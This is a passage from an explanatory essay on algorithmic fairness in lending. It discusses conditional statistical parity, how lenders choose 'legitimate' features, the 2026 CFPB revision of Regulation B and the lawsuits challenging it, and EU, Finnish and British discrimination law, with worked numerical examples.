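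The argument that lenders are not responsible for the injustice behind a feature works less well for credit history than for income. Lenders did not set the applicants' wages, but they did decide who got earlier loans, on what terms, and which late payments to overlook. A bank can hardly attribute an applicant's thin credit file to injustice by others if its own past refusals helped to create it.

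Another reply is that ignoring real risk to close a gap can harm borrowers, because some will get loans they cannot repay. *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* derives conditional statistical parity from a more general principle of equal benefit, but only by assuming that an approval is worth as much to someone who will default as to someone who will repay. That assumption is doubtful for loans. If a lender approves 100 more people who each have a 70% chance of repaying, about 30 will default and may end up with debts, fees and a worse credit record.

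Hertweck and colleagues make the same point with a medical example. One group has more babies with a severe disorder because it was unjustly exposed to pollution. A treatment before birth cures the disorder but causes migraines. With a perfectly accurate test, doctors would treat more patients from that group. Equalising treatment rates would mean withholding the cure from somebody who needs it or causing migraines in somebody who doesn't need the treatment, so the injustice behind the difference is no reason to equalise the rates.

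Lending rarely resembles this example, because no lender has a perfect test and most people who are refused a loan wanted one. In the calculation above, 70 of the 100 extra borrowers would repay. The appeal to borrowers' interests therefore justifies using features that measure risk accurately when the risk is high enough that a loan is likely to do more harm than good, but not features that overstate the risk for one group.

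A gap can also be objectionable without an unjust history. Hertweck and colleagues imagine rescue drones after a flood. The drones save more lives per flight in the crowded city than in the suburbs, where most members of one group prefer to live. Sending nearly all the drones to the city would save the most people, but it would leave that group with almost no chance of rescue. Hertweck and colleagues argue that fairness calls for at least a move towards equal chances, even though nobody has wronged the people in the suburbs.

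### Can sex be separated from its features?

Each of these accounts treats sex or race as separate from income or employment. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann (2020) reject that separation in *What's Sex Got to Do With Fair Machine Learning?* They argue that many supposed effects of sex are part of what sex is as a social category.

They compare it with religion. A researcher could try to measure the effect of being Catholic while holding belief in papal infallibility and attendance at Sunday Mass equal. But these beliefs and practices are part of Catholicism itself, not effects of some separate property of being Catholic. An individual Catholic may skip Mass, but if all Catholics gave up these practices, the word "Catholic" would mean something different.

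Causal graphs assume modularity, which means that one link can be changed while the others stay the same. In the Berkeley admissions case, this requires imagining that women and men choose departments in the same way while sex keeps its present meaning. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann object that the association of mathematics with men is part of that meaning, and part of what makes sex discrimination a special kind of wrong. Refusing somebody because of attached earlobes would be irrational but not discrimination in this sense, because nothing else in society depends on earlobes.

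Conditional statistical parity makes no causal claims, so the objection does not affect how it is calculated, but it may undermine how the result is usually interpreted. If shorter employment is part of what it means to be a woman in a given society, then an auditor who compares only men and women with equal lengths of employment has removed some of what the audit should examine, and cannot describe the remaining gap as the effect of sex alone. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann think that one first has to work out what makes up the category of sex, and then argue about which decisions are fair. They do not conclude that every decision based on such a feature is wrong.

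Mossé, Schechtman and colleagues (2025), in *Modeling Discrimination with Causal Abstraction*, defend causal models against this objection. They give the example of a bird that has learned to peck at red things. When it pecks at a crimson object, it is true both that it pecks because the object is red and that it pecks because the object is crimson, and the two are not separate, competing causes. Mossé and colleagues argue that race is likewise a summary of more detailed attributes, which may include appearance, ancestry and social position, so changing somebody's race in the model means changing some of those attributes.

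This works neatly only if different ways of making the change have about the same effect. A lender might react to a woman's first name but not to a career break. An experiment that varied names would then find discrimination, while one that varied career breaks would not. Mossé and colleagues accept that researchers still need moral judgement to decide which comparison matters, but their method also requires them to list the attributes that belong to the category. An auditor could use such a list to check L, since a feature that helps to make up the protected attribute is a poor justification for a gap between groups.

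Other critics worry about sorting people into groups. *Racial categories in machine learning* (2018) argues that using racial classifications, even fairly, reinforces them, and Carey and Wu warn against treating social groups as rigid categories. But without categories, an auditor cannot measure gaps between groups, and a lender that discriminated would be harder to catch.

### Choosing features until the gap disappears

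Because people disagree over what counts as legitimate, a lender can choose the list of features that suits it. Ten candidate features give 1,024 possible lists, including the empty one. A lender that tries them all can publish the list with the smallest gap, and may find a respectable argument for each feature on it. This search will also tend to select proxies, such as "relationship" in the census data.

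*Fairness Hacking* (2023) compares such behaviour with p-hacking, in which researchers try many analyses and report the one that gives a significant result. The paper covers adding or dropping protected attributes and switching between fairness measures, but the comparison applies equally to choosing legitimate features. *Fairness Hacking* argues that existing safeguards against p-hacking would help when people change the protected attributes but keep the same fairness measure.

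One such safeguard is to fix the analysis in advance. A lender or regulator could publish the features in L, the bands for each feature, and the reason for including it before anyone calculates a gap. To add a feature later, the lender would have to report the results with and without it.

Requiring a lender to list legitimate features in advance prevents it from searching afterward for features that close the gap between groups, but it does not make the list fair. A lender that has worked with its data for years may already know which features will close the gap and can propose them from the start. The safeguard works better if someone other than the lender writes the list, or at least can reject it.

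## Who decides in the United States?

For about fifty years, American regulators could make a lender justify a feature that caused it to refuse one protected group more often than another. If the lender couldn't, the feature did not count as a fair reason for the gap. In 2026 the federal agency that writes the rules for consumer credit gave up this power. Plaintiffs in two lawsuits are trying to restore it, and some states have similar powers.

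### What federal credit law forbids

According to the CFPB's *Equal Credit Opportunity Act (Regulation B)* (2026), Congress passed the Equal Credit Opportunity Act in 1974 to stop lenders from discriminating by sex or marital status. In 1976 it added race, colour, religion, national origin and age. It also protected people who receive public assistance and people who have exercised their rights under consumer credit law.

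The Act does not list legitimate features. Regulation B, which implements the Act, lets a lender consider any information it obtains, as long as it doesn't use the information to discriminate on a prohibited basis. This is close to the "benevolent viewpoint" in the previous section, since a feature is acceptable until somebody shows what is wrong with it. The Federal Reserve Board wrote the regulation, and the CFPB took it over in 2011.

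Age is the one protected attribute that a lender may use in a credit score. The scoring system must be "demonstrably and statistically sound", and the lender must keep checking that it still predicts risk. Under Regulation B, the lender may not count old age against an applicant, so applicants aged 62 or over must receive at least as many points for their age as the most favoured younger group. If a lender gives 10 points to people in their twenties and 20 points to people in their fifties, a 70-year-old must get at least 20, even if the lender's records support a lower number.

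A loan officer who decides without such a system may consider age only to assess a specific element of creditworthiness. For example, the officer may ask whether an applicant will retire, and lose income, before the loan is due.

These rules allow age as an input to a score, but they don't settle whether age can explain a gap between women and men, which is how Verma and Rubin used it in the German credit example.

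### The three steps of a disparate impact claim

Regulation B recognised disparate impact from 1977 under the name "effects test". The Board took the idea from employment law, in particular from *Griggs v. Duke Power*, the case about the diploma requirement. A claim had three steps:

| Step | What has to be shown | Who has to show it | Role of the conditioning set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unequal effect | A neutral practice puts a protected group at a disadvantage | The person who complains | The challenged feature stays out |
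| Business necessity | The practice meets a legitimate business need | The lender | The feature may enter if the lender succeeds |
| Less discriminatory alternative | Another practice would meet the need as well with less unequal effects | The person who complains | The feature drops out again if the challenge succeeds |

The regulation's official commentary used a minimum income for an overdraft as its example. Suppose 1,000 women and 1,000 men apply, and 600 of the women and 800 of the men earn the required $30,000. The lender approves 90% of those who earn enough and refuses everybody else. It therefore approves 54% of the women and 72% of the men, a gap of 18 percentage points.

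If an auditor compared only applicants who met the minimum income, the gap would be zero. But that minimum is the practice in dispute, so controlling for it at the first step would end the case before the lender had to justify it. The claim therefore starts from the 18-point gap.

At the second step, the lender has to connect the minimum to creditworthiness. It might show that 15% of people below $30,000 default, compared with 5% of people above. How strong the connection must be is open to dispute. Bartlett and co-authors, for instance, would count only risks that the lender bears.

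A lender's defence can still fail at the third step. Suppose a limit on debt payments relative to income predicts default as well as the minimum income does, and 720 women and 800 men meet it. With the same 90% approval rate, the lender would approve 64.8% of the women and 72% of the men. The gap would shrink to 7.2 points at no extra risk to the lender, so it could no longer defend the minimum income as necessary.

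At the second and third steps, courts and regulators made the final decision about which features belonged in the conditioning set. They could reject a feature that predicted repayment if a fairer alternative worked equally well.

### How examiners compared applicants

Federal examiners also checked whether lenders applied their own standards evenly. Five banking regulators described how to do this in the *Interagency Fair Lending Examination Procedures* of August 2009. For each reason a lender gave for refusing applicants, the examiner found the refused applicant from a protected group who had come closest to meeting the lender's standard. The examiner then looked for approved applicants from the comparison group who were no better qualified on that standard.

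Suppose a lender's limit for debt payments is 43% of income, and it refused three women whose payments were 44%, 47% and 52%. The examiner would start with the woman at 44%. If the lender had approved men at 45% and 48%, it would have to explain why. If the lender said the men had large savings, the examiner would check whether the woman did too and whether the staff had asked her about them.

This method can catch favouritism that doesn't show up in averages, because it focuses on borderline cases, where staff have the most discretion. But the examiner relies on the lender's policy and explanations to choose which features to hold equal. A lender with a pointless limit therefore passes if it applies the limit to everyone. Only a disparate impact claim could challenge the limit itself.

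The federal government had begun to drop disparate-impact reviews of lenders before the CFPB changed Regulation B. In July 2025 the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which supervises national banks, told its examiners to stop conducting them.

### The 2026 revision

The CFPB published its revision on 22 April 2026, with an effective date of 21 July, according to the law firm Cooley's *CFPB Finalizes Significant Changes to Regulation B*. It had received about 64,500 comments on the proposal, most of them opposed, and adopted it as proposed. The revision makes three main changes:

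| Subject | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral practices with unequal effects | Could be unlawful without a business need, or if a less unequal practice would serve as well | Lawful unless the lender intends a feature to work as a proxy |
| Discouraging people from applying | Covered acts and practices as well as statements | Covers only words and images |
| Special purpose credit programmes run by for-profit lenders | Could restrict loans to people of a certain race or sex | May not use race, colour, national origin or sex |

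The first change matters most for conditional statistical parity. The regulation now states that the Act does not provide for the effects test. Using a neutral feature breaks the rule only if the feature is a proxy "designed or applied with the intention of advantaging or disadvantaging individuals" because of a protected attribute.

Suppose one lender adds postcodes to its model to keep out Black applicants, while another lender's software selects postcodes from hundreds of possible features because they predict repayment. Both lenders may refuse exactly the same people, but only the first breaks the revised rule. Proving a violation requires evidence of the lender's intent, which is harder to find when software chose the features.

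The second change affects people who never apply for credit, so comparisons of approval rates cannot include them. The National Fair Housing Alliance's *Complaint for Declaratory and Injunctive Relief* (2026), which opened the first lawsuit against the revision, objects that lenders could now leave groups out of their advertising or avoid opening branches in their neighbourhoods. The CFPB replies that discrimination before an application can still be challenged, and that the old rule had a chilling effect on lenders' business and speech.

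The third change concerned special purpose credit programmes, which had given lenders a way to reach groups who would otherwise not get credit. In August 2026, seven federal agencies also withdrew guidance from 2022 that had encouraged such programmes (Volkova, 2026, *Federal agencies reverse Biden-era credit guidance*).

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces the Act against many nonbank lenders, followed the CFPB in ending enforcement of disparate-impact claims, Berry (2026) reported on 7 August 2026 in *FTC, like CFPB and others, won't enforce disparate impact*. The FTC argued that claims without discriminatory intent exceed its authority and in effect make companies base decisions on race, according to Law360's *FTC Abandons Disparate Impact For Discrimination Cases*. It also gave up a related theory of "unfair discrimination", according to Auto Remarketing's *Additional insight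 into FTC’s move involving disparate impact from Hudson Cook* (2026).

### The dispute over the law's wording

The CFPB argues mainly from the text of the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, which makes it unlawful to "discriminate against any applicant" on the basis of a protected attribute. The Supreme Court has recognised disparate impact under other laws whose wording refers to the effects of an action, such as the Fair Housing Act, which forbids landlords and sellers to "otherwise make unavailable" a home because of race. The CFPB finds no such wording in the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and concludes that Congress banned only intentional discrimination.

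The plaintiffs in the first lawsuit reply that "on the basis of" is language about effects, because the Supreme Court used the phrase in *Griggs* to describe barriers to employment. This argument is not very convincing. As the CFPB notes, the court also used "because of" in that case with no apparent difference in meaning, and either phrase can describe a motive.

Another part of the Fair Housing Act, section 805 on home loans, is a better comparison for the plaintiffs. It forbids lenders to "discriminate against any person" because of race and has no wording about effects either, but the Supreme Court accepted disparate impact claims under it in 2015, in *Inclusive Communities*.

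The CFPB answers that section 805 has an exemption for property appraisers that would be pointless if the law covered only intentional discrimination. The exemptions in the Equal Credit Opportunity Act are different. The one for age, for instance, lets a lender use a protected attribute directly, so it has a purpose even if the Act covers only intentional discrimination. This difference is real, but the CFPB also concedes that the court explained its reading of section 805 only briefly, so it is hard to predict how much the difference would matter.

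The plaintiffs have more support from the history. A Senate report on the 1976 amendments says courts and agencies may "look at the effects of a creditor's practices" and cites *Griggs* as a guide. Congress rejected bills in 1995 and 1997 that would have limited liability to intentional discrimination. In 1994 the Justice Department and other federal bodies agreed that the Act covers disparate impact, and the National Fair Housing Alliance says the government held this view until the revision.

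The CFPB does not deny that the reports support disparate impact, but it argues that they can't override the text. It also argues that Congress's later failure to amend the Act is little evidence that Congress approved of how courts had read it. Some commenters who supported the revision added that the reports came two years after Congress wrote the original ban. The CFPB also considers the court decisions weak support. By its count, two federal appeals courts have accepted disparate impact under the Act without analysing the text, and two have assumed it applies without deciding the question.

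The Supreme Court has never ruled on the question. A judge who thinks the wording is clear will probably side with the CFPB, while one who finds "discriminate" ambiguous has good reason to consult the history, which favours the plaintiffs.

### Does the effects test push lenders towards quotas?

The CFPB also argues that disparate-impact liability can undermine the Act's purpose. A lender that fears liability may avoid new methods that would have expanded credit. It may also examine how each policy affects racial groups and change the policy to even out the results. The CFPB is concerned that this amounts to treating people differently by race, which would raise a constitutional problem. It didn't decide the constitutional question, but in June the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel decided it for employment law (see the first section).

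The National Fair Housing Alliance and its co-plaintiffs respond that the CFPB offers no example of racial balancing from the five decades in which the test applied. They point to changes lenders did make, such as in how they treat non-taxable income and applicants with criminal histories. They add that the supply of credit is not fixed, so removing an unnecessary barrier helps everyone it kept out.

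In the overdraft example, the lender approves 108 more women and as many men as before when it replaces the minimum income with the debt limit. It applies the new limit to everyone and doesn't look at any applicant's sex. To that extent the plaintiffs are right that an alternative need not favour anyone. But the lender chose the new limit partly because it was better for women, the kind of choice that worries the CFPB. Setting different thresholds for women and men would be a much clearer case of unequal treatment.

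Some evidence suggests that the test encourages useful changes. The complaint quotes the Innovation Council, whose members include fintech companies such as Block and Upstart, calling disparate impact a "pro-innovation framework for preventing discrimination". Other industry groups told the CFPB the opposite and said examiners had applied the test inconsistently. Neither side's comments measure how the test changed the number or cost of loans.

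### The two lawsuits

The National Fair Housing Alliance and Rise Economy, two non-profit organisations, filed the first suit on 27 May 2026 in the federal district court in Washington, D.C. Two companies that help lenders test for discrimination, BLDS and SolasAI, joined the suit. The two non-profits were the first consumer advocacy groups to sue over the revision, according to the Consumer Financial Services Law Monitor's *Consumer Advocacy Groups and Other Plaintiffs Challenge CFPB's Regulation B Subpart A* (2026).

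The plaintiffs also claim that the CFPB made its decision improperly. They say it relied on speculation, failed to analyse costs and benefits properly, and allowed only 32 days for comments, including Thanksgiving. They also say that its acting director, Russell Vought, held the post unlawfully. The CFPB maintains that it explained its reasons and that the large number of detailed comments shows people had enough time. If the plaintiffs won only on these points, the court could cancel the revision without deciding whether the Act covers disparate impact.

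The National Urban League, a civil rights organisation, and the Massachusetts Association of Community Development Corporations filed the second suit on 29 October 2026. The case is before the federal district court in Massachusetts and challenges the same three changes. The National Consumer Law Center and the Legal Defense Fund represent the plaintiffs. Rouzer (2026) announced the suit for the Center in *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections*.

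NCLC (2025) had already argued in comments on the proposal that legislative history, regulation and case law all recognise disparate impact under the Act. Law360's *CFPB Faces 2nd Suit Over Bid To 'Erase' Fair Lending Rules* reports that the new suit widened an ongoing legal battle.

Judges can interpret the Act differently from the revision, and the CFPB accepts that courts have the final say on what a law means. A rejected applicant could therefore still bring a disparate impact claim and ask a judge to disagree with the regulation. But the Act protects lenders who follow an official rule in good faith, even if a court later strikes the rule down, so a lender could argue that it relied on the revision.

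### Mortgages are different

The Fair Housing Act still provides a separate basis for disparate impact claims over home loans. The CFPB's revision doesn't apply to that law, and an agency cannot overturn the Supreme Court's decision in *Inclusive Communities*. Mortgage applicants and fair housing groups can sue even if federal agencies bring no cases.

Fair housing groups need money and evidence to challenge the features a lender uses. According to Good Morning America's *Fair housing groups file lawsuit arguing federal rule*, the National Fair Housing Alliance says the administration has proposed eliminating the budget for a programme that funds fair housing non-profits. If fewer groups can afford to investigate, a mortgage lender may have the same legal duty but be less likely to have to defend its features.

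As a result, the legal test oddly depends on the type of loan. Suppose a lender uses the same score for mortgages and car loans, and the score includes a feature that lowers approvals for Black applicants. As federal agencies now apply the law, a mortgage applicant can demand a business justification for the feature, but a car buyer has to show that the lender intended to discriminate.

### States that still ask for a justification

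In July 2025 the Massachusetts Attorney General announced a $2.5 million settlement with Earnest, a student lender. One of the disputed features was the cohort default rate, the share of a school's former students who default on their federal student loans within a few years. The Attorney General alleged that using this rate in Earnest's model disadvantaged Black and Hispanic applicants, and that the company had failed to test its models for such effects.

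If a model takes off two points for every percentage point of a school's default rate, a graduate of a school with a 12% rate loses 24 points and a graduate of a school with a 3% rate loses 6. The two may have the same income, debts and payment record and still score 18 points apart because other students at their schools defaulted at different rates.

A school's default rate may still predict repayment, perhaps because it reflects what graduates earn. But if the applicant has a job and a credit history, the lender can use those instead. As with a postcode, an auditor who compared only applicants from schools with the same default rate could miss the disadvantage that concerned the Attorney General.

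The settlement shows that a state can hold a lender accountable for using a single feature. It is not a court ruling, so it doesn't establish whether the default rate is always illegitimate or how well the rate would have to predict repayment to be acceptable.

Other states have written more general rules. New Jersey's Division on Civil Rights adopted regulations in December 2025 that set out how disparate impact works under state law. Colorado's 2024 law on artificial intelligence, as first passed, required companies to take reasonable care to protect people from discrimination by systems that help decide who gets a loan. The duty covered unlawful unequal effects as well as unequal treatment. In 2025, the legislature postponed the law's start from February to June 2026.

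### Who still has a reason to justify a feature?

Mortgage lenders, and lenders in states that enforce their own rules, are still subject to other laws after the CFPB's revision. A lender that operates nationwide may find it cheaper to test one model for every state than to build a separate one for states with stricter laws. Several commenters told the CFPB that these laws would limit the effect of its revision, and one expected banks to keep their compliance programmes largely unchanged.

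The ban on intentional proxies gives every lender a weaker reason to record why it chose a feature and how well the feature predicted repayment. That record is a defence if somebody accuses the lender of using the feature to exclude a group, but it only has to show an honest purpose. The lender no longer has to look for an alternative with less unequal effects.

For a car loan or credit card in a state without its own rule, the main remaining pressure on lenders is commercial. One industry commenter argued that lenders already have every incentive to lend to creditworthy people and to drop policies that prevent it. That incentive should lead them to drop features that predict nothing, like the diploma requirement in *Griggs*, but it will not lead them to drop a proxy that slightly improves predictions. They also gain nothing by replacing that proxy with an equally accurate feature that narrows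 the gap between groups.

BLDS and SolasAI say they have lost work because lenders are cutting back on testing. They have a financial interest in the case, but their claim fits the change in incentives. Some lenders may also fear that testing has become risky. Industry groups asked the CFPB to confirm that lenders could still estimate applicants' race or sex to check their own decisions and evaluate how their policies affect different groups. The CFPB declined to add such assurances to the regulation. A lender that stops testing will not know which of its features need a justification.

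## Who decides in Europe and elsewhere, and inside a lender?

In the European Union, a lender has to justify using a neutral feature that puts a protected group at a disadvantage, even if it intended no harm. No European law gives a complete list of the features that can be justified. Courts decide case by case, and few cases have concerned credit scoring, so much of the choice is left to the people who build the models.

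### Direct and indirect discrimination

The EU sets minimum standards in directives, which each member state writes into its own law. *Algorithmic Unfairness through the Lens of EU Non-Discrimination Law* (Weerts, Xenidis and colleagues, 2023) explains that the directives protect fewer attributes in lending than in employment. An employer may not discriminate by sex, ethnic origin, religion, disability, age or sexual orientation. For goods and services, which include loans, the directives cover only sex and racial or ethnic origin, though member states can add more. Neither list includes income or social background.

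Direct discrimination means treating somebody less favourably because of a protected attribute. It requires no bad intent, and the law allows almost no excuses for it. It also covers treatment based on features that are "inseparably linked" to the attribute, as pregnancy is to sex.

Indirect discrimination occurs when a neutral rule puts a protected group at a particular disadvantage compared with others. The rule is still lawful if it pursues a legitimate aim by appropriate and necessary means.

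*Jyske Finans*, a Danish case about a car loan, shows how hard it can be to classify the use of a feature as direct or indirect discrimination. The lender demanded extra proof of identity from an EU citizen because he was born outside the EU. The Court of Justice, the EU's highest court, held that this was not direct discrimination because country of birth is not inseparably linked to ethnic origin. It did not find indirect discrimination either, because nobody had shown that the rule put a particular ethnic group at a disadvantage.

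Wachter and colleagues object that a rule can favour one ethnic group even when the people it burdens belong to many different groups. If nearly everyone who avoids the extra check is ethnically Danish, the rule is not neutral just because the others have a variety of ethnic origins.

### Two points at which a feature can enter

In an indirect discrimination case, a feature can be used to determine who is comparable with whom or to justify a disadvantage. The choice affects who has to prove what.

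A hypothetical lender approves 75% of applicants with full-time jobs and 25% of those with part-time jobs. Among its applicants, 600 of the 1,000 women and 900 of the 1,000 men work full time, and the rest work part time. The lender therefore approves 55% of the women and 70% of the men.

If a court decides that full-time and part-time workers are not in a comparable situation, it compares women and men with the same working hours and finds no gap. The claim then fails before the lender has to defend its rule, as in the American overdraft example. If the court treats all applicants as comparable, the 15-point gap remains, and the lender must show why working hours matter.

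A person who complains must first present enough evidence for a judge to presume discrimination. The burden of proof then shifts to the lender. This first step is harder for a rejected applicant who must prove that part-time workers are comparable with full-time workers than for one who can start from the overall gap. The lender can also try to rebut the presumption later by arguing that the groups were never comparable.

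The case that introduced indirect discrimination into EU law, *Bilka*, supports starting from the overall gap. A department store excluded part-time workers from its pension scheme. The court noted that many more women than men worked part time, and asked whether the exclusion met a real business need. If it had compared only part-time women with part-time men, it would have found no difference, because the store excluded both.

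To be justified, a rule must be an appropriate and necessary way to achieve its purpose, and a lender that could achieve the same purpose with less unequal effects has to do so. In Europe, the lender must prove that its rule is necessary, whereas in the American test described in the previous section, the person who complains has to find the less unequal alternative.

It is unsettled whether profit alone is a legitimate aim. *Price discrimination, algorithmic decision-making, and European non-discrimination law* (2025) notes that courts usually accept a company's aim easily, but that the Court of Justice has never explicitly accepted higher profits. The court has also ruled that a government can't justify discrimination merely because it saves money, and that rule might apply to companies by analogy. A lender has a stronger argument if it says its aim is to get its loans repaid.

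A lender may then point to its model's accuracy. Weerts and colleagues think a court might accept accuracy on test data as a justification, but warn that it means little if those data are biased, for example because lenders overlooked men's late payments.

### How large must the disadvantage be?

European courts rarely set numerical limits. In *Seymour-Smith*, a British rule let workers claim compensation for unfair dismissal only after two years in a job. Men met this requirement more often than women (77.4% against 68.9%), but the Court of Justice did not think the difference was considerable on its face. Women were nonetheless 38% more likely than men to fail the requirement (31.1% against 22.6%).

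According to the same judgment, the best way to compare groups is to compare the proportions of men who do and do not meet a rule with the proportions for women. Wachter and colleagues call this the court's "gold standard", but find that the court often ignores it. In several cases the judges looked only at the people who lost out and asked whether most of them were women. Women's shares of 80% to 89% were enough, and one of the court's advisers thought 60% would not be.

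This shortcut works badly for minorities. Suppose 10 Black and 100 white people apply for a loan, and the lender refuses all 10 Black applicants and 10 of the white ones. Black applicants make up only half of the refusals, so a judge looking for a clear majority would see no problem, even though the lender refused every Black applicant and only 10% of the white ones.

### The case for a standard measure

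Wachter and colleagues therefore propose conditional demographic disparity as the standard first evidence when an algorithm may have discriminated. It compares a group's share of refusals with its share of approvals among similar applicants, and so considers both outcomes, as the gold standard requires.

They also give a practical reason for a common measure. People can often sense discrimination by a human, for instance from a remark at an interview, but an applicant rejected by a model sees only the rejection. Any discrimination may be visible only in statistics, which most individuals can't afford to produce. With a common measure, both sides would argue about the same figures, and the court would avoid a "battle of numbers".

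Judges using the measure would still decide which features to hold equal, how large a disparity is too large, and whether the lender had a good reason for it. Wachter and colleagues argue that only courts and regulators have the democratic legitimacy to make these decisions.

Their proposal creates a problem by placing the features at the first stage of a case. In the example above, holding working hours equal gives a disparity of zero, which would end the case if it were the only evidence. Wachter and colleagues offer the measure as evidence for the first stage, but they also seem to use it as a justification. When they apply it to the Berkeley admissions, they say that holding the department equal justifies the disparity. A court could avoid the problem by asking for the disparity with and without each contested feature, and requiring the lender to justify any feature that narrows it.

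Weerts and colleagues doubt that any single measure or threshold can show that a system complies with the law. The Court of Justice seldom relies on statistics, and the legal meaning of a gap can depend on its history. In *YS v NK*, a cut to large pensions mainly affected older men. The court's adviser argued that this effect merely reflected men's higher pay and their greater number in management, so the cut did not make an existing inequality worse. On this reasoning, a court might treat a 10-point disparity against men differently from a 10-point disparity against women.

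This criticism rules out an automatic verdict, but Wachter and colleagues do not want one either. It does not show that judges would be better off without the figures.

### Testing the measure

Koutsoviti Koumeri, Legast and colleagues (2023), in *Compatibility of Fairness Metrics with EU Non-Discrimination Laws*, tested the measure on models trained to satisfy statistical parity. They used data on reoffending, incomes and law-school admissions, so the results do not concern lending. For each dataset they held one feature equal: earlier convictions, education or average grades.

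They expressed both measures as ratios, where 1 means parity. The table shows what happened between racial groups when they pushed the models towards equal overall rates:

| Data | Overall parity, before | Overall parity, after | Conditional measure, before | Conditional measure, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reoffending | 0.72 | 0.82 | 0.71 | 0.57 |
| Incomes | 0.39 | 0.73 | 0.07 | 0.49 |
| Law-school admissions | 0.51 | 0.79 | 0.61 | 0.71 |

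Overall parity improved in all three cases, but on the reoffending data the conditional measure got worse. A lender that closes its overall gap may therefore create a gap among similar applicants, as the manager in the first section did.

Koutsoviti Koumeri and colleagues also interpret the difference between the two ratios as the part of the gap that the chosen feature explains. This is a mistake because the ratios measure different things. If 100 men and 100 women apply and a lender approves 90% of the men and 80% of the women, the ratio of approval rates is 0.89. Women make up 47% of approvals and 67% of refusals, and dividing the first share by the second gives 0.71. The two ratios differ even though no feature has been held equal, so the difference between them cannot be the part of the gap that a feature explains. Comparing the same measure before and after the change, as the table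 does, avoids this error.

They would like the law to set a numerical margin. The law would presume discrimination when a result fell outside the margin, and a person who complained would have to prove it when the result fell inside. Developers would then know what to aim for. But the strictness of a margin for a conditional measure depends on which features the measure conditions on, and a developer who may choose those features can often get inside the margin without changing any decisions.

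### The Finnish decision

A Finnish tribunal has examined a lender's features one by one. In July 2015, a man in his thirties from a sparsely populated area tried to buy building materials online on credit, according to AlgorithmWatch's *Finnish Credit Score Ruling raises Questions about Discrimination*. The finance company Svea Ekonomi refused him. Finland's Non-Discrimination Ombudsman took the case to the National Non-Discrimination and Equality Tribunal, which ruled on 21 March 2018, according to the European Data Protection Board's notice *The Data Protection Ombudsman ordered Svea Ekonomi to correct its practices*.

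Sargeant and Magnusson (2025), *Formalising Anti-Discrimination Law in Automated Decision Systems*, gives the fullest account in English. The company's scoring system sorted people by sex, first language, age and place of residence. It gave applicants points based on how common bad credit records were in each group, according to population statistics. It used no information about the man's income or finances. Women scored higher than men, and Swedish speakers scored higher than Finnish speakers. The man would have got the credit if he had been a woman.

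The Tribunal accepted that assessing creditworthiness is a legitimate aim, but it rejected the way the company had used all four features:

| Feature | The Tribunal's reasoning |
|---|---|
| Sex | EU law forbids its use as a risk factor in financial services |
| First language | It divides applicants along ethnic lines without a compelling reason |
| Place of residence | The company had no evidence that the area showed whether an individual could repay |
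| Age | Not justified here, but might be for young people with a short credit history |

The Tribunal also named features that the company should have considered, including income, spending, debts, assets, guarantees for other people's loans, and whether a job is permanent or temporary. An auditor of a Finnish lender could start from this list when choosing the conditioning set, though the Tribunal was deciding what belongs in a credit assessment and did not address whether these features can justify a gap between groups.

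The company had defended its method on economic grounds. The Tribunal found multiple discrimination, which it classed as direct, according to *Algorithms in credit scoring* by Equinet, the European network of equality bodies. The Tribunal banned the practice and set a €100,000 fine, payable only if the company continued. The case depended on Finnish law, because the EU directives do not protect against age or language discrimination in lending.

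The Tribunal objected to judging a person solely by the behaviour and characteristics of others. This is more workable if it means that a lender has to look at the applicant's own finances and not only at the groups the applicant belongs to. Taken literally, it would rule out all credit scoring, since even a model that uses the applicant's income relies on how other people with that income repaid.

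According to the Ombudsman's statement, published by Equinet, other creditors were using similar scoring without assessing applicants individually. A separate regulator, the Data Protection Ombudsman, later ordered Svea Ekonomi to explain the logic of its automated decisions to a person who had complained.

### Rules on data and automated scoring

The EU's Consumer Credit Directive of 2023, which member states were due to apply from 20 November 2026, resembles the Tribunal's list. It requires lenders to base their assessments on income, expenses and other financial and economic circumstances. Lenders may not use data from social networks or sensitive data such as ethnic origin, religion and health. The directive does not count sex and age as sensitive data, so limits on their use have to come from discrimination law.

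The EU's AI Act of 2024 classifies systems that assess people's creditworthiness as high-risk and requires their developers to check the training data for biases that could lead to unlawful discrimination. These duties were originally due to start in August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them. The Act does not specify which features can explain a gap between groups.

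Singapore asks financial firms to justify their choices instead of giving them a list to follow. Under principles its central bank published in 2018, a firm should be able to justify each personal attribute it uses in an automated decision, and any decision that systematically disadvantages a group. Veritas, an industry project led by the central bank, has worked out how to apply these principles to credit scoring. Because the firm writes its own justification, the result depends on how critically anyone reviews it.

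### Legitimate features in British law

After leaving the EU, the United Kingdom kept discrimination law similar to the EU's. It protects more attributes in lending than the directives, including age, disability and religion, although financial firms may use age to assess risk. Direct discrimination generally has no defence, even when the motive is good. British courts have not yet published a judgment on a scoring algorithm like the Finnish one, so Sargeant and Magnusson try to work out how the law would apply to one.

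They imagine a true model that gives each person's actual chance of repaying. A feature is legitimate if it would belong in that model. Income would, but hair length would not, because it has no effect on repayment even though it may correlate with sex. Whether a feature is legitimate also depends on the setting. A postcode carries information about flood risk for home insurance, but not about a student's merit for a university place.

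This is stricter than the earlier test of whether a feature predicts repayment, which hair length might pass because it is a proxy for sex. But nobody can observe the true model, so a lender still has to rely on a plausible account of how the feature affects repayment.

Sargeant and Magnusson then define a criterion called conditional estimation parity. Let ε be a model's estimate of an applicant's chance of repaying minus the true chance. Among applicants with the same legitimate features, the average error must not depend on the group:

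E[ε | L, G] = E[ε | L].

An example from an earlier section shows how conditional estimation parity differs from conditional statistical parity. Among people with a certain credit record, 94% of women and 90% of men repay, and a model that ignores sex gives everyone 92%. The scores are equal, as conditional statistical parity requires, but they are 2 points too low for women and 2 points too high for men, so the model fails conditional estimation parity. A model that gave women 94% and men 90% would meet that criterion, but it would probably have to use sex, and a man refused a loan as a result could complain of direct discrimination. If women and men with the same record repay equally often, the two criteria are equivalent.

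Sargeant and Magnusson read the Finnish case as a failure of both criteria. They argue that the Tribunal saw no legitimate difference in creditworthiness between the groups, so any difference in scores must have been an error. This goes too far for sex, because the women's higher scores came from statistics on bad credit records, which may have been correct. The Tribunal rejected sex as a feature because the law forbids its use, and the law can forbid a feature that predicts repayment. It is clearer to ask separately whether a feature is accurate and whether the law permits it.

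### Choices inside the lender

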